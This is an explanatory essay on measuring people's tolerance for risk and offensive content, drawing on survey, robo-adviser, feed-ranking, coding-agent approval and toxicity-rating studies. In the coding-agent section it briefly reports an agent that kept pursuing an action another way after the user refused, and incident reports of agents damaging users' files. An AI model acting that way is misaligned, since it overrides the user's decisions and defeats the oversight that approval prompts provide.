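In the most famous experiment on framing, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One program had a guaranteed result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the programs were described in terms of lives saved, 28 percent chose the gamble, compared with 78 percent when they were described in terms of deaths. In lottery experiments, too, many people who are cautious about gains take risks to avoid losses, although this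 reversal is much weaker when the money is real. So an assistant that asks Pat about "time saved" may record more caution than one that asks about "time lost".

People also choose differently when they learn the odds from experience. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) offered students a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4 points. Among students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 88 percent of those who learned about it by pressing buttons to sample outcomes. Many people draw only a few samples and so see the bad outcome less often than its odds would suggest. Much of this gap probably comes from how people perceive the risk rather than how much risk they will accept. Matt has made the same tight connection twice without trouble, but two successes are too few to show how risky it is.

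Asking for prices can also make the same person seem to both enjoy and avoid risk. Suppose a ticket gives a 50% chance of winning $20, so it is worth $10 on average. Pat might refuse to sell it for less than $11, which suggests she enjoys risk, but pay no more than $7 to buy it, which suggests she avoids risk. Holt and Laury cite experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata that produced this kind of contradiction. To avoid it, Holt and Laury used choices instead of prices.

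There is less direct evidence on whether people respond differently to percentages and sums of money, but the results on real stakes give a reason to expect it. People turn down large gambles that they would accept if every prize were 20 times smaller, so the amount matters as well as the proportions. A question about a 20 percent loss doesn't specify the amount, so someone thinking of a $2,000 account may accept a percentage loss that they would refuse for their life savings.

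The range of a scale can change answers even if the question stays the same. YouGov's *How do scale ceilings affect “compensation demand” survey responses?* reports an experiment that asked people how much they would want to be paid for making a video about their political beliefs. The highest amount on the scale differed between groups. A lower maximum cut off the high answers and also shifted the others. The experiment was about payment rather than risk, but a slider for violent content also has a maximum that someone has to choose.

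### Reversing the answers in an investment questionnaire

Lottery experiments don't show whether experienced investors are as easily influenced when their own money is at stake. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, first surveyed members of an American association of individual investors, most of them affluent. One question asked how far a $100,000 investment could fall in a year before the loss became intolerable, with options from 10 to 40 percent. Twenty-eight percent of respondents chose the 40 percent option when it was listed last, and 39 percent chose it when it was listed first. The order of options had no such effect on answers to factual questions, such as age.

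They then ran a trial with a large Chinese robo-adviser, an automated service that recommends investments based on an online questionnaire. The service scores 11 questions about risk tolerance, income, experience and financial knowledge, and sorts users into five classes from C1, the most cautious, to C5. Users with even account numbers saw the lowest-scoring answer first, while users with odd numbers saw the highest-scoring one first.

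In slides from May 2026, Yan and colleagues give the class of each of the 7,141 users:

| Class | Lowest-scoring answer first | Highest-scoring answer first |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 161 (4.5%) | 78 (2.2%) |
| C2 and C3 | 11 (0.3%) | 10 (0.3%) |
| C4 | 1,673 (47.2%) | 1,476 (41.0%) |
| C5 | 1,697 (47.9%) | 2,035 (56.5%) |
| Total | 3,542 | 3,599 |

Reversing the order of the answers put about 310 more people in the top class than the other group's percentages would predict. Nobody answered in both orders, so the trial can't show which individuals would have changed class. But the difference implies that the order determined the class of roughly 9 percent of users, and possibly more. Among 3,142 new users who joined after the trial, those with odd and even account numbers had similar scores, so the account numbers did not cause the difference.

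Users in class C1 could not invest in stocks, and only users in class C5 could buy the riskiest products. Among the 1,746 people who bought robo-advised products, those who had seen the highest-scoring answers first put an average of 3,280 yuan more into the service's aggressive strategy. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size, but substantial compared with the average purchase of 27,840 yuan. Users who saw the highest-scoring answers first were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy any robo-advised product. Yan and colleagues suspect that some users received riskier recommendations than they wanted and decided not to invest.

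If people favor whatever is near the top, the original and reversed orders both bias the result, in opposite directions. In that case, the original order is no more correct than the reversed one, and the trial doesn't show anyone's true class.

### Raising a risk until the patient refuses

Medical researchers can measure a personal threshold more directly with the threshold technique. They offer a patient a treatment with a fixed benefit and vary one of its risks until the patient's choice changes. The highest risk the patient still accepts is called the maximum acceptable risk.

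*Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* gives an example in which participants imagined having joint pain and a 60 percent chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. A treatment would reduce that chance to 20 percent but could have side effects. If a participant accepted the treatment, the next question raised one of its risks, and if they refused, the next question lowered that risk. The other risks stayed the same.

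*Maximum Acceptable Risk Estimation based on a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Veldwijk, DiSantostefano and colleagues, 2023) gave a similar exercise, the threshold technique, to 982 British adults and compared it with a discrete choice experiment. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between treatments that differ in many ways at once, and researchers calculate the acceptable risk from the pattern of choices. The two methods gave compatible results for serious infections and serious side effects, but for mild side effects the threshold technique gave a maximum acceptable risk 32.7 percentage points lower.

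Either method could have caused the gap between the two figures. The threshold questions about mild side effects started at a risk of 5 percent, which may have lowered the answers. The choice experiment never presented participants with a risk above 10 percent, so the researchers had to extrapolate far beyond that to get their higher figure.

Two methods can give similar average estimates but different estimates for the same person. Sutphin, Wallace and Reed, in *Means Can Be Deceiving*, used two methods to ask 249 people how much extra risk of dying within five years they would accept for a device that made repeat procedures on their arteries less likely. The averages were similar, but for 48.2 percent of participants the two estimates differed by more than 2 percentage points, which is large relative to the baseline risk of death of 8 percent. A regulator could use the average to decide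 whether to approve the device, but an assistant acting for one patient would need a reliable estimate for that patient.

The evidence on starting values is mixed. In a related method, the time trade-off, people choose between a longer life in poor health and fewer years in full health, and the number of healthy years is adjusted until they find the two equally good. In *Influenced from the start*, researchers randomly varied the number of healthy years offered first. The average value people gave a state of health rose by 0.19 between the lowest and highest starting points, on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health.

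Most researchers who varied the starting value in the threshold technique found no statistically significant effect. Percy and Llewellyn-Thomas did find one when they asked people to choose between resuscitation and a "do not resuscitate" order. For one group, the odds started at certain survival without brain damage and got worse, while for the other they started at certain brain death and improved. The first group gave up on resuscitation at odds that many people in the second would have accepted. An assistant that starts with a very safe flight connection and gradually makes it tighter might similarly find Pat more demanding than one that starts with a very risky one and gradually makes it safer.

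### Designs that help, and designs that only look neutral

Giving each person a single list, or asking the most important question first, prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. In the experiment by Harrison and colleagues, this lowered the estimated *r* from 0.74 to 0.57. Real payments reveal caution that hypothetical questions do not, but no travel company will pay its users to gamble with thousands of dollars. Developers might instead compensate by making every user's setting a little more cautious. However, 49 of Holt and Laury's 93 participants were no more cautious with real money, which suggests that this adjustment would make the setting too cautious for more than half of users.

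Repeating a measure reduces random error. Two equally noisy lottery tasks with independent errors and a reliability of 0.25 each would have a combined reliability of 0.40. But asking twice won't remove a bias that both versions share, such as one caused by putting the riskiest answer at the top. The statistical correction that Bokern and colleagues used leaves each person's score as noisy as before.

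When Holt and Laury left out people who had switched back and forth between the safe and risky options, the average number of safe choices typically changed by less than 0.2, so removing them has little effect on a group estimate. Harrison and colleagues instead treated such people as having a wider range of possible values for *r*. If a user's inconsistent answers left an assistant with a wide range, that would be a reason to ask another question.

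In the experiment by Andersson and colleagues, a list with equal numbers of cautious and bold options made people with lower cognitive ability appear less cautious than others, even though such a list looks fair. Starting a threshold exercise in the middle of the scale is also less fair than it looks, because the middle is still a starting value and depends on where the developer put the ends.

Randomizing the order of answers is standard practice in surveys because it balances the bias across a large group, but it doesn't help an individual who sees only one order. If Pat's robo-adviser randomized the order by account number, as the Chinese service did, her eligibility to buy the riskiest products might depend on whether her number was odd or even. Asking her the key question in both orders, some time apart, would at least show whether her answer depends on the order.

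## Do people act on the tolerance they state?

Even a well-worded question can get an answer that doesn't match what the person does. Suppose Pat tells her assistant that she wants long layovers, but her booking history shows that she chose the short one on four of her last five trips. The assistant has to decide whether to follow what she said or what she booked.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference that an AI agent could try to match. Stated preferences are what a person says she wants or would accept. Revealed preferences are those that best explain what she does. Deep preferences are those that would best satisfy her deeper values and commitments. Pat says she prefers the long layover, but her revealed preference seems to be for the short one. If getting home before her children are asleep matters most to her, her deep preference might be to pay more for a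 direct flight, which she has never requested or booked.

An assistant could reasonably follow Pat's words, her habits or her deep preferences. If she knows that she books in a hurry and hopes the assistant will do better, it should follow her words. But if she calls herself careful because she remembers one bad night at an airport, and has been happy with short layovers for years, her bookings are the better guide. Deep preferences matter most when both her words and her habits are based on a mistake, but they are also the hardest to learn. Clatterbuck and colleagues set them aside because a developer who put them ahead of both a user's words and her conduct would have to impose constraints that did not come from the user.

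Here, "revealed preference" refers to what people do in everyday life. Economists also use the term for choices in paid lottery tasks, which hardly correlate with self-reports.

### Stated tolerance and investments

People's stated willingness to take financial risks is only loosely related to whether they own investments. The Dutch results from Bokern and colleagues imply that about 41 percent of people who score one standard deviation above average on this willingness have investments, compared with 30 percent overall. Most people at that level therefore have none.

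Bokern and colleagues cite three other surveys, with mixed results. Among 11,418 Swedish twins, risk preferences measured by self-reports and hypothetical lotteries were strongly associated with most of the five behaviors examined. Among 661 people in the United Kingdom, no measure was significantly related to more than two of eight behaviors, and among 1,122 people in the Netherlands, none was related to any of six. The two smaller surveys did not correct for noise, and the Dutch one divided its participants among several measures, so both could easily have missed weak links.

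A person who says she tolerates risk may have no investments for reasons other than caution. She may have no money to spare (low risk capacity) or overestimate the danger of the stock market (inaccurate risk perception). Her partner may also have made the decision, since the Dutch records cover whole households.

Agreement between a score and a portfolio can mislead too. The Chinese robo-adviser kept the users it rated most cautious out of stocks, so their portfolios would match their scores even if the questionnaire had misjudged them. The Dutch researchers avoided this problem by asking their own questions, separately from any sale.

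A falling market is a harder test, because investors who said they could accept a loss now face a real one. Weber and colleagues surveyed British investors during the 2008 crisis and found that they moved hypothetical money away from stocks while describing their attitude to risk much as before. Because the money was hypothetical, the survey doesn't show who sold real shares.

To find out whether a questionnaire identifies the people who will sell in a crash, researchers need to link each client's score from before the crash to their trades during it. Even then, clients may sell or hold for reasons other than their risk tolerance. An investor with high tolerance may sell because she has lost her job and needs the cash, and one with low tolerance may hold because he never looks at his account.

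### What people engage with and what they ask to see

Social media companies can observe far more behavior than an investment firm can. Their ranking algorithms mostly predict what each user will click on, like, share or linger over, and then show more of it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had selected for each user, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

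Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so their behavior favored the algorithm. But participants rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. The difference in ratings is modest, and many users probably did want some of the angry tweets, but the extra time people spent on the site was not a reliable sign that they wanted the political content.

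The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. However, the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own political side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. A real platform might avoid this, because it could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome.

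A content filter that learned Pat's offense tolerance from her clicks could set her threshold too high, because she lingers over angry posts she would rather not see. A filter that relied on her ratings might hide insults to her own party and leave insults to the other party in place.

Some kinds of behavior fit people's statements better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and used a language model to label the values expressed in each post. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified.

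Participants' own reposts and likes also fit their stated values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the user's party. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply to posts because they object to them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply may bring the user more posts of the same kind. The evidence on individual actions is thin, with 961 actions from 149 people, and nobody has tested experimentally whether objection explains the replies. Even so, it would be unwise to treat every reply as a sign that the user tolerates the post.

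### When impulses and considered wishes conflict

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post on a feed, the considered self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. But each post also has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next post before the considered self can decide to leave. Let *v* be the average value of a post that the considered self wants to read, and *W* the value of whatever else the user could do with the time. The expected number of posts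 per session is

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the expected net benefit to the considered self is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the user wanted to read, and the second covers those she read only on impulse.

Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1. On a feed with *q* = 0.875 and *p* = 0, Pat reads 8 posts on average, wants all of them and gains 8. On a feed with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.75, she also reads 8 posts on average, but she wants only 5 of them and gains 5 − 3 = 2. A company that sees only how long her sessions last cannot tell the feeds apart.

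If the company makes the second feed more tempting by raising *p* to about 0.83, her average session grows to 10 posts and her benefit falls to zero. If *p* rises any further, her considered self expects to lose by visiting, so she stops using the site. The company sees engagement climb steadily until one of its most active users suddenly leaves. In the model, this happens even if the company cares only about her welfare, because it mistakes engagement for a measure of what she wants.

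Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the two feeds apart. The company could ask users how long they want to spend on the site and compare the answers with how long they stay. It could also insert a short break, which will hardly affect Pat if she still wants to read but gives her a chance to reconsider and leave if she is continuing only on impulse. Many departures right after breaks would therefore suggest a high *p*.

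The model is built on the assumption that the considered self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so it doesn't prove that the considered self is right. The assumption is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who thinks she should watch only lectures and underrates how much she needs to relax.

### Approving what an AI agent does

People can click "approve" as automatically as they read the next post. AI agents that write software ask for permission to run commands or change files, so their logs contain many small decisions about risk. The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

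Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40 percent. Users may become more tolerant of risk as they gain experience, or they may have learned that the agent makes fewer mistakes than they feared, which is a change in risk perception. Some may also have wanted this setting from the start but taken a while to find it, since the product asked for approval by default.

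Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, but interruptions are a poor measure of caution because people interrupt for many other reasons. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

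Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cast doubt on how much thought users give each approval. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they were willing to say no to larger proposals. However, they may have rejected many of the plans for reasons unrelated to risk.

Anthropic also had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fading attention is a likelier explanation for that drop than a greater tolerance for danger. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them more careless than they would be at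 work. Anthropic used these results to justify a new default, an automated check that blocks risky actions and lets the rest through without asking.

Other research suggests that concern about risk is only loosely connected to how carefully people approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 68 percent were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking personal data, and 62 percent about unsafe commands. About three quarters knew of at least one incident or worrying practice involving agents, but they were no more careful about approvals than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They may be cautious about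 code but relaxed about commands, or they may have run out of patience.

Some users approve everything because the product gives them no good alternative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not clearly explain what the action would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. A user who approves it may have a low tolerance for losing files but not realize that any are at risk.

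Even refusals can be hard to interpret. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. A user who finds that refusing changes little has less reason to refuse, and if she then approves more requests, the increase would reflect resignation.

Defaults also affect the record. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began turning on the automated check by default in new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. A user who never opened the settings would have looked cautious in July and trusting in September without deciding anything. For the same reason, a content filter that a user has never touched is ambiguous evidence of their tolerance.

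### Ninety-five approvals out of a hundred

Suppose three people each approve 95 of 100 permission prompts. Matt reads every prompt and accepts a fair amount of risk. Pat reads every prompt and accepts very little. Lee doesn't read them and clicks "approve" 95 percent of the time, whatever the prompt is about.

| User | Harmless prompts approved | Risky prompts approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
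| Matt | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95 |
| Pat | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 95 |
| Lee | about 85 of 90 | about 10 of 10 | 95 |

An assistant that looked only at the approval rate would give all three the same threshold. Matt and Pat differ in tolerance, but their approval rates match because Pat's agent happened to propose fewer risky actions. To tell them apart, the assistant needs to estimate the risk of each action, which is the *s* in the threshold rule.

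The same estimates help distinguish Matt from Lee. All five of Matt's refusals were for risky actions. If Lee refuses five prompts at random, the chance that all five are among the ten risky ones is about 1 in 300,000. So Matt's log is strong evidence that he reads the prompts, provided the risk estimates are good. A real user might fall between the two, for example by skimming for alarming words such as "delete" and approving everything else.

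A planted prompt would be a more direct test. Matt takes risks to get something in return, so the prompt should describe an action that would do serious harm and bring no benefit, such as deleting the project's only backup while fixing a spelling mistake. Even a high risk tolerance would give him no reason to approve that. The prompt should state the consequence plainly, because otherwise a user who didn't understand the command would look like one who didn't read it. As in Anthropic's experiment, approving the prompt must not run anything dangerous.

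Suppose the assistant thinks that a user is equally likely to read the prompts or not, and that readers would refuse the planted prompt 90 percent of the time and non-readers 5 percent. If the user approves it, the probability that he isn't reading rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 percent. His other approvals then provide almost no information about his tolerance, so the assistant has to learn it in some other way.

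Planted prompts add to the prompts that already wear people out, and users who discover them may feel tricked. A developer could instead record how quickly people respond, since nobody reads a long command in half a second, or occasionally ask users what their last approved action did.

### Should an assistant follow words or conduct?

Economists have tended to trust what people do more than what they say. Mata and colleagues report that many regard self-reports as little more than "cheap talk", because people face no consequences for calling themselves bold or careful. Someone who books a tight connection risks missing a flight. Past bookings are also the same kind of decision that a travel assistant will make, so the assistant doesn't have to work out how a score from 0 to 10 translates into layovers.

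Mata and colleagues reply that evidence should decide which measures are better, and in the Dutch data self-reports did better than paid tasks. But their reply uses conduct as the standard for judging statements, so it can't show that Pat's statement should take precedence when it conflicts with her bookings.

The argument for following her statement is that delegation gives her a chance to act better than she usually does. An assistant that copied her rushed bookings would repeat her mistakes. She can also read and correct her statement, whereas she may never learn what an algorithm has inferred from her clicks.

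However, people often state a preference without considering what it will involve. A developer may ask to approve every command, receive 300 prompts in an afternoon and stop reading them. Her conduct then shows how much interruption she will put up with, which her statement left out. Statements can also be as impulsive as scrolling. If the order of the answers can change an investor's risk class, some people are answering questionnaires without much thought.

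A developer also cannot simply correct for the gap between stated and actual tolerance, because its direction varies. In Holt and Laury's experiments, people were more cautious with large sums of real money than in hypothetical choices. Developers who use AI agents, by contrast, often approve actions less carefully than their stated concerns suggest.

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend combining observation with direct feedback, such as asking a user how satisfied she was with a trade. Asking is especially useful when what a user says conflicts with what she does. Pat's assistant could point out that she asked for long layovers but usually books short ones, and ask her why. If she has come to like short layovers, the assistant should update her threshold. If she regrets those bookings, the assistant should keep to what she said. If her employer's booking site offered only short layovers,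 her bookings are not evidence of her tolerance.

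## Can tolerance for offensive content be measured?

A travel assistant can compare what Pat says with what she books. A content filter can learn less from behavior, because people click on many angry posts they would rather not see. Most evidence on offense tolerance comes instead from raters paid to label comments for training classifiers. These raters disagree so often that some researchers now measure the raters as well as the comments.

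### How far people differ

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments came from a pool of 107,620 posts on Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15 percent. The researchers had deliberately included many borderline comments, so people would probably disagree less about an ordinary feed.

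People also disagreed about what was wrong with a comment. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose the same labels for it (such as insult, threat or profanity) only 0.4 percent of the time. This is a problem for a sensitivity profile because Pat may set a low threshold for threats and a high one for insults, but the classifier may label different comments as threats than she would.

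Several characteristics predicted how strictly people rated comments. The third column below shows how much each one multiplied the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the others constant. The last column applies that multiplier to someone who would otherwise call 30 percent of comments toxic.

| Characteristic | Compared with | Factor | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
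| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

Being a target of toxic content and witnessing it had opposite effects on how participants rated comments. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathize with other victims, while witnesses compare each new comment with worse ones they remember. However, participants reported these experiences after rating the comments, and the rating may have influenced what they counted as toxic content in their own past.

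### What a personal threshold gains

The researchers then tested whether one classifier could serve such different people. They used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a comment from 0 to 1 by how likely readers are to find it toxic. Participants had also said which comments they would not want to see. Filtering with the best single cutoff for everyone matched those preferences 37 percent of the time. A separate cutoff for each person matched them 68 percent of the time on average. Separate cutoffs for demographic groups helped much less. Grouping by age worked best, at 44 percent.

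The gain from personal cutoffs is probably smaller than it looks. The single cutoff was right only 37 percent of the time, so reversing every decision would have made it more accurate. It did so badly because the researchers chose it to maximize the F1 score, which gives credit for catching unwanted comments but not for correctly showing the others. They also describe no test on new comments, and a cutoff fitted to 20 of Pat's answers will match those 20 better than her next 20.

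The individual cutoffs are hard to interpret too. For 21.6 percent of participants, the best cutoff was 0, which hides everything. Some of them may have wanted that, but the same result can arise when the classifier's scores are unrelated to what a person wants hidden. Suppose Pat wants 10 of her 20 comments hidden, and the scores don't help find them. Hiding all 20 catches every unwanted comment and gives an F1 score of 0.67. Hiding the 10 with the highest scores catches about 5 of them and gives 0.5. The procedure therefore sets her cutoff at 0, although she wants to see half the comments.

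This is an error in *s*, the estimated severity in the threshold rule, and no choice of *t* can correct it. Perspective's scores correlated with participants' ratings at only 0.39. The comment "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. Newer models would probably judge severity better, which would make personal thresholds more useful.

### Separating the comment from the rater

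Suppose Pat calls 12 of 20 comments hateful and Matt calls 5 of a different 20 hateful. Pat may be stricter, or her comments may have been worse. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, separate these explanations with a model that gives each comment a severity and each rater a strictness. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and had 11,143 raters answer ten questions about each comment they saw. The questions included ones on respect, insult, humiliation, violence and dehumanization, according to the catalogue entry for *Measuring Hate Speech*, the public version of the data.

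Each question has several ordered labels. The model predicts the odds that a rater chooses label *k* rather than the next milder label, *k* − 1:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

Here *θ* is the severity of the comment, *δ* is how severe a comment must be before raters agree to that question at all, *τ*ₖ is the extra step needed to reach label *k*, and *α* is the rater's own contribution. Because the formula subtracts *α*, a rater with a high *α* needs a more severe comment before choosing the higher label. In this setting, a high *α* means a more tolerant rater.

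Take a question with only two labels, "insulting" and "not insulting", and let *δ* be 0.5 and *τ* be 0. If Pat's *α* is −1 and Matt's is 2, the model gives these chances that each calls a comment insulting:

| Comment | *θ* | Pat | Matt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 73% | 12% |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 88% | 27% |
| Severe | 4.5 | 99% | 88% |

Matt reacts to the severe comment the same way Pat reacts to the moderate one. The comments' *θ* values differ by 3, as do the raters' *α* values. A filter that has both *α* values can therefore predict how each rater would label a comment that neither has seen.

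The calculation works only if shared comments link the raters, either directly or through other raters. Without such a link between Pat and Matt, there would be no way to tell whether one was stricter or had received nastier comments. Kennedy and colleagues gave each rater 26 comments, 6 from a small reference set and 20 from groups that other raters also received. This linked all the raters in one network.

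The estimates of strictness had a reliability of 0.94, but this can't be compared directly with the 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks. The raters answered all their questions in one sitting, with a median time of 49 minutes, so a bad mood that day would count as part of their strictness, whereas it would count as error in the risk figure. The 0.94 may be too high even for a single sitting, because a rater who misreads a comment will probably answer several of the ten questions wrongly, and the model treats those answers as separate evidence.

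The model also gives each rater only one *α* for all ten questions. If Pat minds dehumanizing language much more than rudeness, her *α* will fall somewhere between her strictness on each. Sachdeva et al. (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that developers can give the strictness estimate to a classifier, which predicts how a particular rater would label a comment. PRISM, a filtering system discussed later, builds on these data.

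### Do raters repeat their own judgments?

Kennedy and colleagues argue that raters who differ in strictness should disagree, and that the important test is whether each rater is consistent. Researchers rarely check for this. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. More than half of those were about machine translation, and only one was about abusive language. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) had already recommended such checks, but could cite no earlier study of hate speech that used them.

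Abercrombie and colleagues then had sixteen Americans label 50 comments as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer both times in 74.4 percent of cases, only slightly more often than two different raters agreed with each other (68.3 percent). The researchers had picked comments that earlier raters disagreed about, and people would presumably be more consistent about clear cases. But an earlier hate speech study by some of the same researchers found almost the same consistency, 74.5 percent.

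Suppose each rater has a settled view of every comment but answers against it at random, with the same probability each time. The 74.4 percent agreement then implies that raters answer against their settled view about 15 percent of the time. Even a filter that knew Pat's views perfectly would match her next answer on only about 85 percent of such comments.

Her overall strictness could still be quite stable, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Over 50 comments, random departures of this size would typically change the number she calls offensive by only two or three. Abercrombie and colleagues report how often people repeated individual labels. That doesn't show whether the strictest raters in the first round were also the strictest in the second, which matters more for a personal threshold.

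A personal threshold helps most with comments on which raters disagree with one another but are each consistent in their own ratings. Only 18 percent of the 50 comments fell into that group. On another 30 percent, raters disagreed with one another and were also inconsistent in their own ratings. These shares depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose. Two experts also read the comments to identify which were subjective and which were ambiguous, but they often disagreed, and their final labels did not explain how consistent the raters had been.

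The evidence on stability over time is far better for risk than for offense. Bagaïni and colleagues drew on data from more than half a million people over up to 20 years, while the retest on offense covers 16 people over two weeks. The retest can't show whether Pat would want the same threshold next year, or how much a harassment campaign would change it. The rating studies are large, but each person answered only once. Risk researchers have also compared people's answers with official records of what they own and owe, but the rating studies didn't compare answers with what people later hide or report.

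Offense research has one advantage over risk research, because people rate the same kind of comments a filter will have to judge. If Pat says how she feels about 20 posts, the developer doesn't have to guess how her answers translate into decisions about posts, as they would if they used a lottery game to predict how she books flights.

### Toggles, word filters and sliders

Many platforms let users set their own limits instead of measuring their tolerance. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines how people understand these controls. The researchers interviewed 24 social media users as they tried four controls on a simulated feed of 30 tweets. The tweets came from Kumar and colleagues' data, and the researchers kept only those on which raters had largely agreed.

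The first control was a toggle that removed all toxic tweets, and the second was a filter for words the user typed in. The other two were sliders with five levels. The intensity slider removed the most toxic tweets first, while the proportion slider removed five more randomly chosen toxic tweets at each level. Only the intensity slider sets a threshold in the sense used here. A user who chose "a little moderation" on the proportion slider could lose five mildly rude tweets and keep the worst ones.

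Participants had trouble working out what the sliders measured. Several found "toxicity" too vague, and one couldn't see why the system treated one insult as worse than another. Three assumed that the system looked for particular words, although the levels came from human ratings. One participant saw so little difference between neighboring levels that he would have preferred three levels instead of five, while another wanted a continuous scale. The researchers acknowledge that their design may have caused some of the confusion about levels.

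Word filters were easy to understand but hard to use well. An Australian participant pointed out that a word many people find shocking is often friendly where he lives. Others worried that filters would hide conversations in which minority groups use reclaimed slurs among themselves. Participants also struggled to think of every offensive word and its misspellings in advance, and one felt very uncomfortable typing a racial slur to block it.

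Another version of the intensity slider showed sample tweets that each level would remove. The examples helped several people understand the levels and notice where their idea of toxicity differed from the system's. Three others said that examples alone did not tell them enough, and one objected to having to read the kind of content she wanted to avoid. Many participants wanted to set the filter by giving examples themselves, for instance by marking unwanted posts as they scrolled.

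The interviews also show why a loose setting is weak evidence of high tolerance. A comedian who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threatening posts because they might warn her of danger offline. Another woman wanted to know if someone she followed began posting misogynistic content so that she could unfollow them. Many interviewees feared missing something important. Using their settings to measure tolerance would make it seem that these posts did not bother them.

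A slider's direction, meaning whether it sets how much to filter out or how much to let through, can matter as much as its levels. In 2021 the chipmaker Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool that filters abuse out of voice chat in video games. Users set sliders for how much of each category, such as aggression or misogyny, they wanted to hear. Some people welcomed it, including a trans woman who was tired of muting abusive players one by one. Others objected to treating racism as an adjustable setting, or asked why the victims should have to do the filtering. Similar sliders on the streaming site Twitch caused no such outcry. Jhaver and colleagues suggest this may be because Twitch's sliders set how much to filter out, while Bleep's let users request "most" or "all" of the aggression.

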